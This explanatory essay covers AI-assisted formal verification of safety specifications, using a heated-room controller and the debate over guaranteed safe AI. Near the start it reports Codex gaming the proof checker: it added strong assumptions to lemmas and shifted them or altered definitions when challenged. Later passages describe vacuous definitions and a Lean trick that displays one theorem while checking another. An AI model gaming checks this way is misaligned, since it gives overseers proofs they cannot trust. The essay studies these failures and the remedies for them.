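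Shreyas Srinivas used OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.2, to try to formalize a famous result about distributed computing. The result concerns computers that must agree on something even though messages may be delayed and one computer may crash. The first definitions went smoothly. Then Codex began adding very strong assumptions to important lemmas, and when Srinivas objected, it moved the assumptions elsewhere or changed the definitions. It never proved the main theorem. Srinivas spent less than three hours on the experiment, and Buzzard asked whether a better AI would have solved the problem. A current model might well succeed. But strong assumptions make any theorem easier to prove, so adding them helps a system that is designed only to produce proofs the kernel accepts.

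Chris Birkbeck worried that people wouldn't bother to write a clean version of anything already in sloplib, or wouldn't get credit if they did. Bryan Wang replied, in effect, that companies and individuals would produce AI-written code anyway, and that one shared collection might be better than dozens of abandoned ones that slowly become incompatible. Srinivas thought a shared collection would work only if somebody enforced standards.

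The participants also disagreed about how much work the definitions would take. Buzzard at first thought people could check the important ones fairly quickly. Chris Henson, who mostly reads computer science, said he spends significant effort confirming any definition that AI helped to write. Buzzard then proposed testing AI on the definition of a connected reductive group, a basic object in the number theory he wanted to state, though he admitted he didn't know how he wanted it defined. After reading an expert's notes on the alternatives, he began to fear that reviewing AI attempts would take longer than writing the definition himself. When he tried an inexpensive version of Claude, it left out the condition that makes a group reductive. People had needed three attempts to get some earlier definitions right in Lean.

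As a compromise, Martin Dvořák proposed a library in which AI could add theorems about Mathlib's existing definitions but not public definitions of its own. Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin had planned a similar-sounding collection, called merely-true, in late 2025 but never launched it. Under Dvořák's rule, AI could supply the maximal inequality for the heating proof, since Mathlib already defines supermartingales, but it couldn't supply a definition of a safe controller.

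### A definition that makes every controller safe

Suppose an engineer asks an AI system to formalize the safety requirement for the heated room. A controller is now any rule u that decides how many degrees to remove each hour, so the temperature deviation follows

x(t+1) = x(t) − u(x(t)) + w(t).

The original controller has u(x) = 0.2·x. The AI system defines "safe" as follows. A controller u is safe if, for all disturbances w(0), w(1), w(2) and so on that

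- are independent, with mean 0 and variance 0.01, and
- never exceed 0.05 degrees in either direction,

a room that starts at its set temperature has at most a 1% chance of being 5 degrees or more from it at some time in the next 24 hours.

The first condition comes from the world model. The second might come from a document that gives the thermometer's precision, which the AI system has mistaken for a limit on the disturbances. Each looks reasonable, but no disturbance can satisfy both. If w never exceeds 0.05 in size, w² never exceeds 0.0025, and since the mean is 0, the variance is the average of w². Hence

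0.01 = E[w²] ≤ 0.0025,

which is false.

A statement about all disturbances of some kind is true if no such disturbances exist, so every controller is safe by this definition, even one that heats the room by 10 degrees every hour or one that switches at random. The AI system could then prove that replacing one safe controller with another preserves safety, or that safe controllers remain safe when they round their calculations. The kernel would accept all of these theorems, even though they would give no information about a room.

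Kontorovich gives a similar example from ordinary mathematics. A student might state that for every ε > 0 there is a natural number N with 1/N < ε, and prove it by choosing N = 0, since Lean takes 1/0 to be 0. He also describes how AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, catches many bad statements by searching for proofs of a statement and its negation at the same time. When he tried it on his own project, it disproved "embarrassingly many" of the intermediate statements he had written, and he could usually see at once which assumption he had forgotten.

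That search would not catch the faulty definition of safety, because the theorem "this controller is safe" is true. The engineer would have to ask the prover something else, such as whether the conditions on the disturbances contradict each other. Better still, the engineer could require an example that meets them all. The obvious candidate, a disturbance of +0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability, has the right variance but breaks the 0.05 limit, so trying it would expose the conflict. Requiring a proof that an obviously dangerous controller is *not* safe would also expose it.

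Such tests take little effort, so an AI system could run them for every definition it writes, but they can't catch every mistake. Suppose the engineer removes the 0.05 limit, but the definition now requires the chance of a 5-degree deviation to be at most 1% *at each hour*, rather than at any time during the day. The definition passes both tests, because some disturbances satisfy its conditions and the controller that adds 10 degrees an hour still counts as unsafe. But it could allow a risk of up to 24% over the day. A person who knows what the 1% was supposed to cover has to notice the difference.

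### Expert review or audit tools?

One remedy is to build specifications from definitions that experts have reviewed and many people have used. Kontorovich feels personally responsible for any formal statement he relies on, whether a person or a machine translated it. He also thinks AI must learn to write polished, reusable mathematics to expand Mathlib. In a passage that Bessis quotes, he calls turning a one-off formalization into library mathematics "canonization", and says it often changes the definitions and sometimes even the theorem.

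Mathlib's reviewers give definitions more attention than anything else, and the lemmas they ask for also test those definitions. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll, who formalized the Riemann zeta function, had to work out what value Lean would give it at 1, where mathematicians leave it undefined. The value wasn't 0. If it had been, the usual statement of the Riemann hypothesis would have been trivially false in Lean, and an AI system might have claimed to have disproved the hypothesis.

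Christian Szegedy, who led the team behind Gauss, told Kontorovich that wrong definitions don't matter much because mathematics corrects itself. He argued that people will find and repair the faults in a useful definition, and that one nobody uses does no harm. The faulty statement about 1/N supports his argument. Anyone who used it to show that the sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, ... approaches 0 would get stuck because N might be 0, and would then correct the statement.

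Kontorovich respects this view but doesn't share it, and it is much weaker for safety proofs. Nobody gets stuck on a definition that counts every controller as safe, since it makes all later proofs easier. A safety theorem may also have no later theorems built on it. Its next user would then be the operator who switches the system on, and an error might be corrected only after an accident.

The other remedy is to help people examine specifications. In her thesis for Safeguarded AI, Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proofs, trust will rest mainly on the specifications and their assumptions. ARIA is therefore funding tools that would show reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Other tools would help people state their requirements, including knowledge spread across several groups, and move between formal text and diagrams. Ammann hopes that a small team could then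 oversee a much larger number of AI agents. The thesis reports no trials of these tools.

A good audit tool might show the engineer a day on which the room has a 1% chance of failure at every hour, so that the engineer can judge whether that is acceptable. It could do this even for a definition that only one building uses, which a general library has no reason to include and Mathlib's reviewers would never see. But the engineer would have far more to audit if an AI system also wrote new definitions of "independent" and "variance". Using Mathlib's versions leaves only the few lines specific to the room to audit, so the two remedies work best together.

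The physicist Joseph Tooby-Smith wondered whether an AI company could pay to reproduce his physics library and overtake it. He concluded that people would still have to judge whether the definitions described mainstream physics and whether others could use them, because Lean would verify only the mathematics.

### Which gaps can AI fill?

AI helps most when a library already defines a concept but lacks proofs about it. An engineer who needs a missing result such as Doob's Lp inequality no longer has to wait for a probabilist to take an interest in it. The same may soon be true of numerical mathematics. UW PLSE's *Autoformalizing Double Rounding* (2026) concerns theorems about number formats that its author had already proved by hand. Some give conditions under which every number in one format also belongs to another. Such results matter for a controller that rounds twice, because 2.46 rounds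 directly to 2 but ends up as 3 if it is first rounded to 2.5.

A safety project can use these proofs even if Mathlib doesn't accept them. The project can keep them in its own repository, where it would have to compile and update them like any other code, though AI may be able to do much of the updating.

New general theories are a harder case. An AI system could probably produce a narrow stochastic integral that is good enough for one building. But if people wanted to build on that integral, Sébastien Gouëzel's objection to an easy definition in the Brownian motion project would still apply, because several narrow versions would be difficult to combine. Someone has to choose a common version and persuade others to adopt it.

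AI can type out the domain definitions, but people still have to make most of the judgements behind them. For example, an AI system could turn the notes from HASH's supply-chain interviews into Lean. It couldn't determine from the notes alone what a supplier had failed to mention, and someone from the industry would still need to review the result.

The argument about incentives therefore no longer gives much reason to expect that useful theorems will stay unproved. It still applies to reviewing definitions and agreeing on shared ones, which is slow work that brings little credit, and AI creates more of it. Funders could pay for that work as well as for computing. In Buzzard's discussion, Artie Khovanov wanted funders to pay expert reviewers with money they might otherwise spend on running a sloplib, but thought that the technology companies and billionaires who fund the field usually prefer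 AI.

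## What can no mathematical library establish about the world?

Even if experts have reviewed every definition in the heating proof and Mathlib contains every theorem it needs, the proof is still about an equation. Someone has to measure the temperature in a particular building to find out whether it follows that equation, with independent disturbances of variance 0.01. The same is true if the mathematics comes from a domain library, ARIA's database or an AI system.

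### Changing one assumption

In the original room, each hour brings a fresh disturbance. Now suppose that someone leaves a window open or a vent shut in the morning, and nobody notices all day. A single random draw w, with mean 0 and variance 0.01, then applies to all 24 hours:

x(t+1) = 0.8·x(t) + w.

Each hour's disturbance still has mean 0 and variance 0.01. An engineer who measured the disturbance at noon on many days would get the same figures as in the old world model.

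The proof fails when it reaches the middle term of the square,

V(x(t+1)) = 0.64·x(t)² + 1.6·x(t)·w + w².

That term no longer averages zero given the history, because w is known after the first hour (x(1) = w). If w is 0.2, the deviation grows from 0.2 to 0.36 in the second hour, and V grows from 0.04 to about 0.13, a rise of about 0.09, while the proof allowed an average rise of 0.01.

Every theorem in the library is still true. The maximal inequality holds for nonnegative supermartingales, but M is no longer a supermartingale. Lean will reject the step if the engineer states in Lean that the disturbance persists, but if the engineer assumes independence, Lean will accept a correct proof that does not apply to the actual building.

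If the disturbance w stays the same every hour, the deviation after t hours is 5w·(1 − 0.8ᵗ), or 4.976·w after a day. Suppose w is 1.005 degrees up or down with a total probability of 0.99%, and zero otherwise. The deviation then reaches 5 degrees on 0.99% of days. The proven figure of 0.96% is wrong for this room, although the room still just meets its 1% specification.

A slower controller does much worse when the disturbance persists. Suppose it removes a twentieth of the deviation each hour instead of a fifth, so that 0.8 becomes 0.95. If the disturbances are independent, x² still grows by at most 0.01 an hour on average, and the proof gives the same bound of 0.96%. But a persistent disturbance now produces a deviation of 14.16·w after a day. If w is 0.3535 or −0.3535 degrees with a total probability of 8%, and zero otherwise, the room fails on 8% of days. If w is normally distributed,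 it fails on only about 0.04% of days, so the failure rate also depends on the shape of w's distribution, which the engineer may not have measured.

### Dickson's case against strong guarantees

In 2024 Andrew Dickson argued that formal verification is unlikely to produce strong guarantees against the major AI threats in the near term. His LessWrong post, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, was partly a response to Tegmark and Omohundro, who say provable compliance is the only way to guarantee control of artificial general intelligence.

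Dickson began with the Perseverance rover. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a tool called PropCheck to show that bugs in the rover's landing software would not make it fail, but the guarantee didn't cover the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis that Dickson cites attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software, so perfect software would leave about four fifths of the risk.

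Extending a guarantee to a physical outcome requires a model of that outcome, and Dickson thinks no adequate model exists for the worst threats. He argues that predicting precisely how a new virus affects a person would require simulating the virus and the whole body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one cell, which the researchers chose for its simplicity. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Predicting the effects of misinformation would require modeling people's minds, and a developer wouldn't know whose minds to model.

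A detailed model also needs detailed data about its starting state. Scientists at Google spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data, which people had to proofread. At that rate, a whole brain would take 1.4 billion terabytes. Dickson expected AI to help with proofs but saw much less evidence that it would soon help with models and measurements.

Dickson's last objection is that someone who receives a valid proof about a DNA synthesizer still has to know that the proof describes the machine on the bench, with no hidden components or manufacturing defects. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the hardware at all. Dickson concludes that guarantees about physical systems need intensive, continuous inspection. Ammann treats this as an open problem for Safeguarded AI and names confidential computing and supply-chain security among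 the fields that might help.

### Omohundro's replies

Steve Omohundro, who had pointed to Mathlib's growth in the same discussion, answered that people can prove things about a system without simulating it. His example was a weight on a spring, which obeys m·x″ = −k·x. Here x is the distance from the resting position, m is the mass and k is the stiffness of the spring. If v is the speed, the energy is

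E = ½·m·v² + ½·k·x².

Its rate of change is v·(m·x″ + k·x), which is zero by the equation of motion. The energy therefore never changes, and since ½·k·x² can't exceed it,

|x| ≤ √(2E/k) for ever.

If a 2-kilogram weight on a spring with a stiffness of 50 newtons per metre starts within 10 centimetres of its resting position, at no more than half a metre per second, its energy is at most 0.5 joules and it never moves more than about 14 centimetres from that position. The example also weakens the objection about starting data, because the engineer needs only upper limits on the weight's starting distance from rest and its starting speed.

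The bound no longer holds if someone pushes the weight, since the equation has no term for a push. Another commenter doubted that such neat simplifications exist for complex systems built from neural networks. Omohundro agreed that intelligent behaviour is likely to be hard to predict in detail, and proposed restricting it instead. Infrastructure would refuse any request from an AI system that didn't come with a proof that it obeyed the rules. Someone would still have to model what the permitted requests do, though not the AI system's reasoning.

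Omohundro also rejected Dickson's claim that physics lacks a complete set of rules. Citing the physicist Sean Carroll, he said that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together cover everything in ordinary human experience. A critic replied that nobody can use these theories to calculate most everyday phenomena. The critic thought that someone who knew only quantum field theory would have no idea what kinds of ice water forms under pressure. Engineers therefore use approximations that suit one application and often rest on experiments. Even a commenter who defended Omohundro's physics said he probably agreed with the critic about formal verification. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that perfect physics would not be enough, since a molecule's toxicity depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws.

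Omohundro also made a more practical argument, using bridges as his example. Engineers build reliable bridges from design rules and tables of material properties, and Lean could check that a design follows the rules. The critic answered that the rules work because designers want their bridges to stand. Someone who wanted a bridge to collapse could look for a design that followed every rule and collapsed anyway.

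Omohundro agreed that present engineering practice probably wouldn't withstand powerful adversaries. He wanted proofs to cover every action available to a specified class of attackers. But an attacker may do something the specification doesn't cover. In a Rowhammer attack, one of his own examples, a program repeatedly accesses certain memory cells until bits in nearby cells flip. If a proof about software assumes that memory keeps whatever a program stores there, the attack can succeed even if the proof is valid.

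Some of the dispute was about what the proofs were supposed to establish. Omohundro wanted to prove that DNA synthesizers make only sequences with a digital signature from a trusted authority, and that they erase their cryptographic keys if anyone tampers with them. He didn't propose proving the sequences themselves harmless. The authority judges which sequences are harmful, so the proof needs no model of the human body.

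Martinez Suñe objected that Dickson had misdescribed guaranteed safe AI, which aims to bound the probability of failure rather than prove that it is zero. Dickson replied that nobody would feel safe with a synthesizer that had even a 1% chance of making a bioweapon, and that a 50% guarantee would probably take nearly as much modelling as a 100% one. A 1% bound is useful for heating a room, where failure means a day of discomfort. For a pandemic, the bound must be so low that small errors in the model could exceed it.

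### Models that allow for ignorance

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply to Dickson and others, accepts that every model differs from the world but argues that a safe model can be vague as long as it is correct. For example, the claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true without specifying the temperature. Such a model, called a sound overapproximation, allows everything the real system can do and possibly more.

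An engineer could build one for the heated room by dropping the assumption of independence. The world model then becomes a set of models, which contains every pattern of disturbances whose squares average at most 0.01 each hour, however the hours are related. Unrolling the original equation gives

x(t) = w(t−1) + 0.8·w(t−2) + 0.64·w(t−3) + …

Let W be the sum of the squares of the day's 24 disturbances. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

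x(t)² ≤ (1 + 0.64 + 0.64² + …)·W ≤ W/0.36.

The room can therefore reach 5 degrees only if W is at least 25 × 0.36 = 9. The expected value of W is at most 24 × 0.01 = 0.24. Markov's inequality limits the chance that a nonnegative quantity reaches a level to its expected value divided by that level, so the chance of failure is at most

0.24 / 9 ≈ 2.7%.

This bound covers independent disturbances, persistent ones and everything in between. Both inequalities are standard and already in Mathlib. But under this bound, the controller no longer meets its specification. To bring the bound down to 1%, the engineer would have to show that the squares average at most 0.00375, or gather evidence about how the disturbances are related. For the slower controller, the same argument gives a bound of 9%. It can't give much less, because the persistent disturbance produced failures on 8% of days.

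Imprecise probability is the general theory of sets of probability distributions, in which an event has a range of probabilities instead of one. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people similarly. The model would list a set of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier would check the specification for every behaviour in the set.

An ordinary Lean theorem can already cover every distribution that meets a given condition. Combining several uncertain components is harder. If a valve divides 4 kilowatts between two rooms in unknown proportions, either room might receive all 4, but adding the two worst cases gives an impossible total of 8. Ammann lists imprecise probabilistic models among the kinds of system that she still hopes her programme will make it possible to verify.

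Critics doubt that sound models of complicated systems can be narrow enough to be useful. One critic, commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, asked how anybody would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. The heating engineer has a smaller version of the same problem. A set containing everything visitors might do includes leaving the door open through a freezing night, and no ordinary controller could be proved safe in that case. The engineer needs evidence about visitors to exclude it.

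A model can work well in practice without being sound. The same post describes a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The researchers approximated the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. This approximation was accurate enough for the robot to beat most people, but nobody had certified how large its error could be.

### Checking the model while the system runs

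A controller can also check the independence assumption while it operates. For the slower controller, two temperature readings give the disturbance for the hour between them:

w(t) = x(t+1) − 0.95·x(t).

Suppose an alarm sounds whenever the disturbance has been at least 0.35 degrees in either direction for five hours in a row. If the old model is right, the chance of such a disturbance in any one hour is at most 0.01/0.35², or about 8.2%. Independence lets the engineer multiply these chances, so the probability that a particular five-hour run triggers the alarm is at most 0.082⁵. A day contains 20 such runs, so the chance of a false alarm in a day is below 0.01%.

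On the bad days in the earlier example, the alarm sounds after five hours, when the room is 1.6 degrees from its set temperature. A backup system then has 19 hours to act. The alarm catches every constant disturbance that could reach the limit within a day, because those below 0.35 degrees are too small to do so. It would miss a repeating pattern of four hours of strong disturbance and one calm hour, and a faulty thermometer could keep it from sounding at all.

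The theorem guarantees 0.96% only if its assumptions hold, and the alarm tests one of them. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* considered such monitoring an excellent idea but "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". That is a fair criticism of anyone who presents the 0.96% as a fact about the building.

The backup needs a proof too, especially where switching everything off is dangerous, as in a moving car. The reply to critics describes black-box simplex, a design that pairs an advanced controller with a simpler, more conservative one. The verifier repeatedly checks that the simpler controller could still bring the system back to safety. Each check covers only a short period, so the model needs to be right for a shorter time.

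These methods need different mixtures of mathematics and measurement.

| Method | Formal mathematics | Measurement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sets of models | Often standard inequalities, as in the heated room | Evidence that the real system belongs to the set |
| Imprecise probabilities | New formal theory for combining components | Ranges for the probabilities |
| Conservative bounds | Certificates that hold for the worst permitted case | Upper limits on disturbances and starting states |
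| Run-time checks | False-alarm rates and a proof that the backup can recover | Reliable sensors and records of how the model has failed |

### How much depends on the library?

Dalrymple and colleagues show how to account for possible errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets a specification for n steps in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For the heated room, an error rate of 0.1% an hour gives 0.999²⁴, or about 97.6%, so model error could add up to 2.4 percentage points to the proven risk of 0.96%. To keep the total below 1%, the engineer would need an hourly error rate of no more than about one in 60,000, which only observations of the building could justify.

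The choice of proof assistant and library affects other risks, including kernel bugs and wrong definitions. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* points out that someone writing a proof can change Lean's syntax and the code that interprets it. A malicious author might use this to display one theorem while the kernel checks another. Widely read definitions and independent checkers reduce these risks, but they can't detect a physical fact that the world model omits, such as an open window.

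A library can still help engineers find out which measurements matter. If it includes general inequalities, an engineer can drop the assumption that disturbances are independent, see the bound rise from 0.96% to 2.7%, and then check whether one hour's disturbance predicts the next hour's. With only a certificate rule for independent noise, the engineer may keep the assumption just because the rule requires it.
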